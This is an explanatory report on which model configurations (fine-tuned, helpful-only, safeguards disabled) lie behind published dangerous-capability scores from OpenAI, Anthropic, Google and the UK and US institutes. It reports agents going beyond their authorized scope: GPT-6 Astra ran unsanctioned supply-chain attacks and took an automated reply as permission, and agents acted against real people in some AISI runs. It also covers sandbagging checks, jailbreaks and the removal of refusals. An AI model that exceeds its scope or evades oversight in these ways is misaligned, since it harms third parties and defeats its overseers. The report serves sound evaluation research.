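Wallace and colleagues then tried other ways to raise the model's score. They trained it on successful solutions from an early version of o3, and they had it propose several next steps at a time and choose the best. None of these methods added more than four points.

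They also estimated what an attacker could gain by trying again and again, with this formula:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance of success in one attempt, k is the number of attempts, and α accounts for a model's tendency to repeat the same failure. If α is 1, the attempts are independent, and twelve attempts at 20% each give a 93% chance of at least one success, as in the earlier pass@12 example. If α is 0.5, the chance is only about 54%. The researchers estimated from the model's results that it would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably couldn't.

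Compliance training and browsing, which helped most in biology, could do little on the cybersecurity tasks. The original model never refused these tasks, so compliance training had no refusals to remove. The fine-tuned model did not try to browse in 74% of its attempts, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as mismanaging time, misusing tools and abandoning promising approaches too early. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively on such skills, and training on 264 more hacking exercises did little to fix the remaining problems.

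The large score increase after fine-tuning came on the one test that the model had refused. ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench are biology tests, but the model did not refuse them and its scores on them hardly changed. The biology and cybersecurity results therefore differ less than they appear to.

The small cybersecurity gain is also weak evidence that nobody could achieve a larger one. The training set had many cryptography puzzles but no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this gap and add that more elaborate scaffolds have helped in other studies. They also tested the models on five simulated computer networks, but every model scored 0% without hints, so those scores can't show whether training brought the model closer to success.

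### Which way the comparisons lean

OpenAI asked how much fine-tuning improved gpt-oss, whether the tuned model reached the High threshold, and whether releasing it would give attackers much that they could not already get from other open-weight models. It answered no to the last two questions, partly by comparing gpt-oss with models it had tested in other configurations.

For the second question, the researchers compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, all from Chinese developers. They did not fine-tune these rivals or give them a browser, and they acknowledge that this understates the rivals' worst-case capabilities. As a result, gpt-oss looks like a bigger addition to the available risk than it was. Where an unmodified rival matches the fine-tuned gpt-oss, fine-tuning the rival too could only strengthen OpenAI's conclusion. All three rivals matched it within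 the margin of error on the Gryphon test, and Kimi K2 came close on tacit knowledge.

The argument doesn't hold for TroubleshootingBench, where gpt-oss scored significantly higher than the three rival models even before the malicious fine-tuning. The researchers didn't test whether the same training would raise the rivals' scores to match, because they lacked the capacity to train every model this way.

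A second bias works the other way, because the small datasets and simple scaffolds may have left some of gpt-oss's ability hidden. If so, a better-equipped attacker might take it further beyond the unmodified rivals. Wallace and colleagues expect that most differences in setup favor gpt-oss, so they are more confident in results where a rival beats it. They also note that test scores don't measure other things that matter to an attacker, such as how easy a model is to fine-tune and how often it makes things up.

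In the Gryphon results, the untuned gpt-oss's score of 0.0% is not directly comparable with the rivals' scores of roughly 67% to 77%. The untuned gpt-oss refused, and the researchers did not try to bypass its refusals. The rivals also refused some questions, but the researchers used jailbreaks and repeated sampling to get answers from them. Wallace and colleagues explain this in the chart's caption. OpenAI did not mention jailbreaks where it described these results in the first edition of the model card, but it added a sentence about them later.

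For the first question, the main comparison was with o3, which OpenAI had rated below High in both areas. In biology, the researchers used a helpful-only o3 with browsing, so refusals did not lower its score. In cybersecurity, they used the production version, which refused only 0.7% of the time. Those refusals could have lowered o3's score slightly and made the tuned gpt-oss look closer to it. The researchers also reported no extra biology or hacking training for o3, which could have had the same effect. The finding that gpt-oss was generally weaker than o3 is therefore fairly reliable.

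The tuned model's rating below High is less certain, because it depends partly on o3's rating being right, and OpenAI had called o3's own scores lower bounds. On ProtocolQA, o3 with browsing had originally beaten the median expert's score of 42%. OpenAI reran the test for the gpt-oss card with certain websites blocked, and every model scored below 42%. Some of o3's earlier success probably came from finding relevant pages online, so the new figure is a better guide to its ability.

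The paper and the model card also used different checkpoints of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues tested a near-final version and warn that their numbers are "not exactly comparable" with the card's, which come from the release version. They describe the two as similar in capability, and it isn't clear which way the difference leans. It may explain some contradictions:

- On tacit knowledge, the paper's text puts the tuned model one point ahead of o3, but in the card o3 is still the best.
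- On the simulated networks, the paper reports some successes with hints and the card reports none.

In the card, OpenAI states that results describe the default model unless otherwise noted, but the biology and cybersecurity sections are largely about the fine-tuned variants. For biology, OpenAI's overall conclusion is that the model fell short of High "under maximum elicitation conditions". A reader who looks up a single chart has to check which variant each bar shows.

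The result of the comparison also depends on when it was made. SecureBio finished its work before Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out, so its open-weight baseline was DeepSeek's model, which the tuned gpt-oss generally outperformed. OpenAI then tested the two newer models itself and found them competitive with the tuned gpt-oss. By the time gpt-oss was released, it no longer looked like a step forward for open models in biology. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of such releases could still take open models to a dangerous level, even if each adds only a little, so they recommend that developers also consider the absolute risk.

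Wallace and colleagues later changed how they described their conclusion in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. In the August 2025 abstract, they wrote that the results "contributed to our decision to release the model". In the abstract of the version for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, they list the same findings but write that the results led them to believe that the "net new harm" from the release is limited. The new conclusion is about the harm from the release rather than OpenAI's decision, and it depends more directly on the uneven comparison with other open models.

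### METR's review of the method

Before the release, OpenAI asked three outside reviewers (METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang) to examine the method. METR received an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data, and transcripts from a maliciously fine-tuned o4-mini. METR did not assess the model as a whole or judge whether OpenAI should release the weights. OpenAI limited the review to suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days.

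METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. At OpenAI's request, it made one material edit, removing a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper. METR says its conclusions did not change.

It made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent:

| Urgent recommendation | OpenAI's response, according to METR |
|---|---|
| Check ProtocolQA for errors | Fixed a version that had overestimated performance and reran all models |
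| Train on data more like ProtocolQA | Added the protocols with inserted errors |
| Show how scores grow with more computing at test time | Published a chart for one test |
| State what a low-resource attacker has | Described the assumed attacker in the paper |
| Give refusal rates before and after fine-tuning | Published results for the variant trained only to comply |
| Publish and justify the criteria for High | Explained why it used ProtocolQA, but published no clear criteria |

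METR wanted refusal rates reported so that readers could tell which failures came from refusing and which from lack of ability. The separate results for the complying variant let readers do this for the Gryphon test, where nearly all the failures before training were refusals. For cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues state that the original model never refused. OpenAI did not give this information with its hacking scores for o1.

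METR writes that OpenAI indicated in the model card that it had incorporated nine of METR's 17 recommendations, but METR's own table adds up to eight: five of seven on elicitation, two of six on additional tests, zero of one on mitigations, and one of three on other information. Of the six urgent recommendations, METR counts five as implemented and the sixth, on the criteria for High, as partly addressed.

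In the card, OpenAI counts 22 recommendations from all the reviewers and reports acting on 11, including nine of the 12 that reviewers had marked as urgent. METR may have mistaken that nine for a count of its own recommendations. Even then, the totals don't match. If all 17 of METR's recommendations are among the 22, the other reviewers made only five, yet they would have to account for six of the 12 urgent ones. OpenAI may have merged overlapping suggestions or counted some differently.

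OpenAI also listed three urgent recommendations that it did not adopt. One was to give the model several tries at every test and keep the best. OpenAI had done this only partly, because it expected little gain. Another was to drop ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it is an imperfect test of real laboratory troubleshooting. OpenAI kept it because removing it would have left a large gap.

The third concerned refusals by closed models. A user can ask a closed model such as o3 for most of a task and turn to an open model for the parts that o3 refuses. A reviewer proposed calculating a combined score for this, but OpenAI declined on the grounds that closed models rarely refused any of its biology tests except the Gryphon one. Most of those tests are harmless stand-ins for dangerous work. A closed model would probably refuse much more of the dangerous work itself, so an open model could help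 an attacker more than its own score suggests.

ProtocolQA mattered so much because, as METR points out, o3 had already beaten the expert baselines on OpenAI's other three biology tests. A model that also passed ProtocolQA might have counted as High. OpenAI told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for High in biology and chemistry, but did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them. The card calls some expert scores "indicative thresholds", such as the 36.4% on TroubleshootingBench, but OpenAI has not published which of them a model must pass. OpenAI describes the final rating as a holistic judgment that also takes account of threat models and safeguards.

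Readers therefore know that the tuned gpt-oss scored about 28% on ProtocolQA, against an expert baseline of 54%. They can't tell whether a model that scored 45% would have been rated High, or how much more training gpt-oss would have needed to get there.

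## Anthropic and Google: which model variant a reported score comes from

OpenAI published results for each stage of the gpt-oss fine-tuning, so readers can see what each step added. Anthropic and Google generally publish a single result for a dangerous-capability test. They have several variants of a model to run the test on, and what the result means depends on which variant they picked.

### How Anthropic chooses among snapshots

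Anthropic calls its checkpoints "snapshots". For the card on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic (2025) ran its dangerous-capability tests on snapshots with ordinary safety training, helpful-only snapshots and the release candidates. Some snapshots did better in biology, others in cybersecurity or autonomy. Anthropic gave all the variants' scores to the executives deciding on safeguards in an internal report. In the public card, it gave the launched models' scores where it had them, and used earlier snapshots for expert red-teaming and trials with human participants.

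The published score could therefore be lower than the one behind the decision. Suppose the final model gets 44% on a test, an earlier snapshot gets 47% and a helpful-only snapshot gets 52%. If the danger line is 50%, the executives will add safeguards because of the 52% score, while readers of the card will see a model that scored 6 points below the line.

Taking the best of several scores introduces its own bias. Suppose four equally good snapshots each answer 100 questions, with an independent 50% chance of getting each one right. A single score then has a standard error of 5 points, and the highest of the four will be about 5 points too high on average. This error does little harm in a safety decision, but it makes the model look more capable than it is, and it grows with the number of snapshots tested.

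Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy at the time required testers to consider what a realistic attacker could gain from scaffolds, fine-tuning and expert prompting. The minimum was basic fine-tuning to make the model follow instructions, use tools and refuse less. This is enough to produce a helpful-only variant that works well with tools, but it falls short of the skill training that OpenAI gave gpt-oss.

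Anthropic was still testing a mixture of variants when it released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes the company's description of its check for sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. Anthropic drew 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests and had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, look for refusals, deliberate inaccuracy and low helpfulness. The transcripts came from two partly trained snapshots, the final snapshot, and a helpful-only snapshot. A refusal count for each snapshot would help readers judge how far refusals had lowered its scores, but in a single count for the whole sample, the helpful-only transcripts would dilute the final model's refusals.

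In the September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic states a simpler default, which is that results come from the final snapshots unless it specifies otherwise. Outside testers may still get different models, since the company gives them versions with harmlessness training, versions without it, or both.

An outside result can come from a model that nobody can buy. Mowshowitz writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR tested an early version of the model behind Mythos 5.2, which was better at AI research than the version Anthropic released. A reassuring result for the stronger version would also apply to the weaker one, but a worrying result might not. METR also estimated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by a factor of about 1.9. That estimate concerns a different, internal model, so it isn't a score for Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz considers the two models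 close enough for the estimate to cast doubt on Anthropic's conclusions about Mythos 5.2. His argument is reasonable, but it depends on his judgment that the models are similar.

### Biology and cyber results over eighteen months

No single test appears in all the Claude cards, because the early tests became too easy for newer models. In biology, the closest thing to a series is the studies with human participants, and in cybersecurity it is the tests of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

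| Model | Biology | Cybersecurity | Configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4, May 2025 | Plans scored 63% with the model, 25% without | Capture-the-flag challenges | Safeguards removed for the biology trial; otherwise the launched model by default |
| Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | CB-1 ability, short of CB-2 | Beat Opus 5 on almost every test | Final snapshot, looser safeguards |
| Opus 5.5, September 2026 | Teams' work put at 8.4 working days | 81.3% of known vulnerabilities rediscovered | Safeguards disabled for the vulnerability test |
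| Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | Teams' work put at 15 working days | 89.6% of known vulnerabilities rediscovered | Looser safeguards |

In the Opus 4 trial, participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and another also had Opus 4 with its safeguards removed. The second group's plans scored about 2.5 times as high. Anthropic decided it could not rule out the need for stronger protection and released Opus 4 with classifiers against biological weapons work. The 63% score was evidence for adding the classifiers. It doesn't measure what customers could do with them on, and Anthropic published no matching trial of the protected product.

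Anthropic gave expert teams 16 hours to work with Mythos 5.2 on demanding scientific problems, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare-earth elements. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days. Thirteen of 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario and 14 of 16 in the rare-earth scenario thought they could not have finished in time without it. These are opinions about what would have happened, so they are weaker evidence than the comparison between groups in the Opus 4 trial. The exercise also bears on CB-2, the ability to replace rare experts, whereas the Opus 4 trial tested help with a weapons plan. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model overrated the novelty of small variations on existing work.

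The teams also had trouble with the product and its tools, and Anthropic's card, as Mowshowitz quotes it, warns that these problems did not necessarily reflect the model's ability. The 15 days therefore partly measure Anthropic's interface. The model might do better with a different scaffold, and an attacker who had stolen the weights could build a better one.

Anthropic based its biology judgment for Opus 5.5 largely on a comparison with an earlier model, Mythos 5.1. Across the tests, Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. The comparison is valid only if the two models were in similar configurations.

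Anthropic's cyber tests have changed more than its biology tests. Its tests for Opus 4 were mostly capture-the-flag exercises. For Mythos 5.1 it reported ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147 and ExploitGym, and three weeks later it reported that Opus 5.5 equaled or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test in the new card. These results compare the models' abilities, not how much hacking help customers can get from the products. Opus 5.5 has classifiers for cyber misuse, which Anthropic had set to block more than strictly necessary while it worked on their accuracy, so ordinary customers could easily get less hacking help from Opus 5.5 than vetted customers got from Mythos 5.1.

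How much the classifiers lower a score depends on the task. Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 let any customer look for vulnerabilities in source code, and Opus 5.5 follows the same policy as Opus 5. If the rediscovery test consists of searching source code, the 81.3% that Opus 5.5 scored "with safeguards disabled" may be close to its as-deployed score. But Fable 5.2 blocks exploit generation and penetration testing, according to Help Net Security, so its as-deployed score on a test of those skills would presumably be far below Mythos 5.2's.

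The clearest pair of results in the Claude cards comes from a simulated influence campaign, which Anthropic runs to test how well a model can plan and carry out covert propaganda. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic reports that the helpful-only version was well below the ability needed to run such an operation by itself, and that the fully trained model continued to refuse. Readers therefore learn about both the model's ability and its safety training from one evaluation. The helpful-only Mythos 5.1 later scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic called that result inconclusive because the test seemed too easy for the model and the targets were simulated people.

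### Fable and Mythos: two products from one set of weights

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 together in June 2026. Like the 5.1 and 5.2 pairs that followed, they differ only in their safeguards, and Anthropic chooses which product to test according to what it wants to find out. It uses Mythos to measure ability and Fable to measure what the general public experiences. In the 5.1 card, the main results apply as follows:

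| Result in the 5.1 card | Variant | Whom it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological risk | Mythos 5.1 | Vetted users, or someone who gets around Fable's classifiers |
| Comparison with Opus 5 on cyber tests | Mythos 5.1 | The same |
| Responses to harmful requests | Mythos 5.1, with and without the instructions used on claude.ai | Vetted users, depending on how they reach the model |
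| Influence campaign | Helpful-only Mythos 5.1 | Someone who has removed the trained refusals |
| Search for severe jailbreaks | Fable 5.1 | Members of the public trying to get around the classifiers |

Anthropic calls the safeguards on Mythos 5.1 "more permissive" in the summary, but says in the methods section that Mythos 5.1 "has no safeguards and reflects the model's underlying capabilities". The first description is more accurate. Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models, so it still has trained refusals, and Anthropic made a separate helpful-only variant for the influence test. A Mythos score is therefore a frozen score with some outside safeguards relaxed, and trained refusals can still lower it.

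Mythos users don't all get the same level of access either. At the launch of version 5.1, vetted customers could join a program that relaxed the life-science safeguards, but the program for relaxing the cyber safeguards was due only "in the near future". Claude Security, which scans a company's code for vulnerabilities, also runs on Mythos 5.1. It is open to all of Anthropic's enterprise customers, so many organizations can use Mythos for this one purpose without joining either program.

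Even Anthropic has mixed up the two names: two days after publishing the card for the original pair, it changed "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections. It also corrected the effort setting (how much the model reasons before it answers) for Fable 5's best result on one test from "max" to "high". In the card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic had similarly corrected a limit of 1 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) to an unlimited budget. The corrections are small, but each one changed the configuration that a reader would have linked to a score.

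Fable's as-deployed score can also change while its weights stay the same. In June 2026 the US government restricted access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It lifted the limits on Fable 5 after Anthropic added classifiers that block more cybersecurity tasks, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic launches new AI models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. Any cyber score for Fable 5 as first released was then out of date. Mythos 5 also returned, but to fewer users.

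With the later classifiers, Fable 5.2 had about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks and about 40% fewer biology blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and Anthropic considers the new safeguards just as robust. Suppose a harmless biology test has 100 questions, the model can answer 80% of them, and the old classifiers block 50 questions while the new ones block 30. If blocked questions count as wrong, the score rises from 40% to 56% even though the model is no more capable. In practice, an older Claude model answers the blocked questions, which would make the rise smaller.

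Some safeguards don't change the refusal rate. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, identifies a background measure that lowers the model's performance on advanced tasks without the user being told. Anthropic's changelog mentions the "initial version" of safeguards on developing frontier language models, which is probably the same measure. If a safeguard works this way, the model answers every question but gets more of them wrong. A tester who knew only the refusal rate and the score would mistake the safeguard for a lack of ability. Detecting it would require running the same questions with the measure switched off, which outsiders can't do.

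### Google's reports

Google's 2024 technical report on Gemini 1.5 gave dangerous-capability results only for the model with its mitigations, so readers couldn't tell refusals from lack of ability. Google has since replaced that model several times and now writes much more about these tests.

Google's definition of its thresholds also doesn't match how it tested Gemini 1.5. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines critical capability levels as the points at which a model could cause severe harm without additional mitigations. A test of the protected model can't show that the underlying model is below such a level unless the testers also show that the protections didn't affect the result.

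In 2025, Google used "alert thresholds", test results set low enough to warn that a model might reach a critical level before the next round of tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the alert threshold for cybersecurity, but Google judged that it was still below the critical level. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) covered four areas of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear information; cybersecurity; machine-learning research; and harmful manipulation. It also took an exploratory approach to misalignment.

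In version 3.1 of the framework, from April 2026, Google added tracked capability levels. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, in the newsletter frontierrisk, these call for an assessment and proportionate mitigations once a risk becomes significant but before it is critical. An alert threshold is a warning that a model may be close to a critical level, while a tracked level is a lower level of danger with its own response. In both cases Google can act on an imperfect score, so it matters less if the tests missed some of the model's ability. How much less depends on the margin below the critical level. If skill training could add 8 points, as in the invented example at the start, a 10-point margin would cover it but a 5-point one would not.

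Google used this language for Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026. Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon* quotes Google's finding that it "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching several significant capability thresholds". The thresholds were the first critical levels for cyberattacks and for help with biological weapons, and the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness, which concerns a model's ability to evade human oversight. Google added mitigations in response.

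"Unmitigated" improves on the Gemini 1.5 report because it ties the conclusion to the model's ability rather than to the protected product. But the word could mean the released weights with the outside classifiers off, a helpful-only variant, or a version with extra training on dangerous skills. "Approaching" is also inexact, since the model could be just below the threshold or some way off. The sentence supports Google's decision to add mitigations, but readers can't derive an adapted score from it.

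Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses dangerous capabilities and safeguards in separate parts. The capabilities part has sections on elicitation in general and for cybersecurity and manipulation in particular. The safeguards part measures which harmful requests the safeguards cover and how well they resist jailbreaks. OpenAI's second framework makes the same separation, which suits people who have to approve a release. It is less convenient for anyone who wants to know how much the safeguards reduce a measured capability, because that requires running the same tasks in both configurations.

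Long reports can have this problem too. The Argon safety report has 217 pages and the accompanying model card 14, yet Mowshowitz often had no way to work out what a score meant. By comparison, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) counted 36 pages on frontier risks in the 122-page Opus 4 card. Mowshowitz also objects that Google compared Argon sometimes with Gemini 3.8 Flash and sometimes with Gemini 3.1 Pro, so that Argon always came out ahead.

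Google, like Anthropic, has more than one group of users. It released Argon first to selected organizations and later to everyone through the Gemini app. Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon promises 'significant leap' in AI coding and cybersecurity* reports the same plan for Carbon, the next model, which went first to cybersecurity companies. If Google changes the safeguards between releases, a score for the first release may not describe the product the public gets.

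### What outsiders can check

Simula compared the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google, but did not test the models. It found that outsiders can't reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest results, because those results depend on internal testing software, proprietary methods, large amounts of computing power or configurations that the public service doesn't offer. It found similar practices at OpenAI and Google. Anthropic disclosed more than either company about how its models compare with competitors' and about contamination (test material in the training data), although it had stopped disclosing some details about contamination.

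The researchers also thought Anthropic had presented some results too favorably. Mythos 5 did worse than earlier models on several safety measures, including resistance to prompt injection, and Anthropic reported this under a reassuring headline. Simula found similar declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

The configuration problem is worst for adapted scores, because outsiders can't get a helpful-only Claude and only vetted customers can get Mythos. But anyone can run a harmless test on Fable and compare the result with a published score, as long as the classifiers haven't changed since. If developers published both scores side by side, outsiders could at least check the as-deployed one, and a good match would give them some reason to trust the adapted one.

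### Publishing only the highest score

A developer can avoid much of this complexity by publishing only the score of its strongest variant. If that variant is clearly below a danger threshold, the weaker ones are too, and a second score would not change the decision. A single score is also harder to misuse, because journalists and salespeople might quote only the low as-deployed score if it were published beside a high adapted one. Testing every variant also takes time, and the final snapshot may be ready only shortly before release.

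The argument works for CB-2 because Anthropic judged that even Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards, lacked this ability. A result for Fable 5.1 would therefore have added little. The argument doesn't work for CB-1, where Anthropic already treats these models as able to help someone make a known weapon. It releases them because it trusts the classifiers, and the highest score can't show whether that trust is justified.

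Readers also can't infer the other scores from the highest one. Suppose two developers each publish 48% for a helpful-only model. The first developer's product refuses 60% of the questions and scores 20%, while the second's refuses almost nothing and scores 47%. The published results are identical, but an ordinary user of the second product can get more than twice as many dangerous answers.

The highest scores can also mislead readers who compare a developer's releases over time. If the highest biology score came from an early snapshot last year and from a helpful-only variant this year, the change in score partly reflects a difference in training. And if the highest biology and cyber scores for one release come from different snapshots, no single model had that combination of abilities.

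## Government evaluators: scores with safeguards switched off

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models that other organizations built. The UK government set up AISI in 2023, and CAISI is part of the US standards agency NIST. Anyone can download and test an open-weight model, but the institutes depend on developers for access to closed models. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with both as voluntary.

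In 2025 Bowen and colleagues found that independent evaluators, including AISI, mostly tested models through the developers' online services, with safeguards on. They thought this might be because evaluators had little access to anything else. Government institutes have since tested several closed models with some safeguards off, mainly to measure hacking ability.

### Claude Mythos Preview: two results under one name

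AISI uses simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges, to test whether a model can carry out a whole attack by itself. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model was the first to finish the attack, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average.

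AISI told the model to attack and gave it access to the network. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens. Results were still improving at that limit, so AISI expected them to improve further with more tokens. The network had no active defenders or defensive software, and there was no penalty for setting off alerts.

AISI did not state whether Anthropic's classifiers were on or whether the model was a helpful-only variant. AISI mentioned no further training, so 3 of 10 is probably a frozen score. Judging by the averages, the model completed about 18 steps even in the seven attempts it didn't finish, so safeguards don't seem to have stopped it early, though they could still have ended some of those attempts.

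A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview. The checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, again with up to 100 million tokens. It also finished Cooling Tower, a range focused on industrial control systems that no model had previously completed, in 3 of 10.

The difference between 3 and 6 is weak evidence of a real improvement by itself. If both checkpoints had a 45% chance of success in each attempt, a gap of at least three would appear about a quarter of the time. The Cooling Tower result makes a real improvement more likely. AISI did not say what Anthropic had changed, so the newer checkpoint may have been more skilled, refused less often, or both. AISI did tell readers that the checkpoint was different, while OpenAI had not made a similar difference clear when it first published the o1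 card.

Other AISI figures have changed between reports. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives GPT-5.5 2 successes in 10 on The Last Ones, while AISI's May figure is 3 in 10. On individual expert-level hacking tasks, Mythos Preview scored 73% in April and 68.6% in the GPT-5.5 evaluation. Extra runs or a revised task list could explain changes of this size.

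AISI explains its token budgets better than its safeguards. To compare models over time, it limited them to 2.5 million tokens per task and used a simple scaffold. It warned that both choices understate what the models can do. Without the limit, the newest models succeeded so often that AISI could no longer estimate how long a task they could handle.

### Which safeguards were off

From July 2026 the labels became more explicit:

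| Published | Models | Safeguards, as the institute describes them |
|---|---|---|
| April and May | Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview | Not stated |
| July | Closed US models, for comparison with Kimi K3 | "System-level safeguards" disabled |
| July | Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI | The model's own safeguards, which did not prevent attacks |
| September | Pre-release GPT-6 Astra | Cyber classifiers off |
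| December | GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol | "Cyber safeguards" disabled |

The three labels for closed models may not describe the same configuration. "System-level" safeguards, such as a cyber classifier, are outside the model's weights. "Cyber safeguards" could also include refusals trained into the model. OpenAI uses both trained refusals and classifiers, so Astra may still have refused some requests with its classifiers off.

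In the July assessment, CAISI (2026) said that it and AISI had disabled the safeguards to reduce refusals and measure "maximal capabilities". The claim about refusals is accurate, but "maximal capabilities" claims too much, because trained refusals may have remained and neither institute reported training the models on the tested skills. It would be safer to call the results frozen scores with outside safeguards off.

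The remaining refusals matter more for some results than for others. For its December report, AISI built a harder range called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted attack route. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Refusals can't have lowered a perfect score, but they could have contributed to Sol's zero. A count of refusals would show whether they did. Lack of ability is the more likely cause, since Sol had carried out attacks in AISI's other tests.

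AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) has the clearest label of the series. Its abstract states that the results "do not reflect performance where safeguards are engaged", such as in public deployment. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI added that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public version has stricter safeguards. Readers still can't tell from either statement how often the public version would succeed.

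AISI also weakened some defenses of the network under attack. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI turned off a Windows security feature that didn't work well in the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings gave the models better access than AISI intended, and nobody was there to respond to the attack. For one browser task in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the private testing company Irregular also disabled the sandbox that would normally contain an attack. These changes are different from switching off the model's safeguards, because safeguards affect who can use the model's ability, while the target's defenses affect whether an attack would work.

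Testing without safeguards carries its own risk. In August, AISI disclosed that agents had acted against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs of one cyber challenge. It attributed 17 of the 19 actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the other two to GPT-5.6 Sol with its cyber classifiers disabled. OpenAI also said Sol's classifiers were disabled, and added that AISI had allowed live internet access to make the agents' conditions closer to a human attacker's. AISI did not allow internet access in the December tests.

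### How the press described the 29.2%

In September, AISI reported that a pre-release GPT-6 Astra carried out supply-chain attacks on out-of-scope targets in simulated security tests. Such attacks reach their victims through software they rely on. Astra completed one in 29.2% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none.

AISI put "in simulations" in both the title and the one-line summary of its post, but mentioned the disabled classifiers in neither. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) mentioned the simulation and the disabled classifiers in its second paragraph, but not in its headline. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* ("can carry out supply-chain attacks") also explained only in the text that AISI had switched off the protections and isolated the test. Someone who saw only these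 two headlines would not learn the test configuration.

The 29.2% appears to come from runs under AISI's original instructions. AISI later rewrote them to say that only certain local systems were in scope, and Astra then completed attacks "occasionally", according to Help Net Security. A reader who combines the percentage with the headline's "despite being told not to" can also mistakenly think that Astra ignored an explicit limit in almost a third of runs.

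Punto Informatico presented the test as confirmation of Astra's hacking ability. But AISI was measuring something that the model did without being asked, and the result depends on two quantities:

completed-attack rate = share of runs with an attempt × share of attempts that succeed

If Astra and Sol had each attempted an attack in 40% of runs, Astra would have succeeded in 73% of its attempts and Sol in about 16%, and the whole difference would come from skill. But AISI found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned activity more often than the older models, so willingness probably explains part of the gap. GPT-5.5's zero doesn't show that it couldn't carry out such an attack, since it may never have tried.

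The percentages are consistent with 48 runs per model, with 14 completed attacks for Astra and three for Sol. If so, chance would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time. The setup is a bigger source of doubt. Astra often asked for permission to attack. An automated reply left the decision to the model, and Astra sometimes treated this as approval. A real supervisor might have refused. AISI considered the main limitation to be that the model may have noticed signs of a simulation and changed its behavior in response.

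AISI noted that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block this behavior, so the rate in the public product should be lower. There is no published figure for the same test with the classifiers on.

Engadget's December article *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* took the time in its headline from the fastest of 12 runs. That run cost about $50, while the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The article gave the median in its second paragraph but didn't mention until near the end that the model was tested without guardrails.

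### Why OpenAI found the opposite

OpenAI reported in the GPT-6 Astra system card that Astra was better than Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorized scope. But AISI, which tested Astra before its release, found that it went out of scope more often than Sol.

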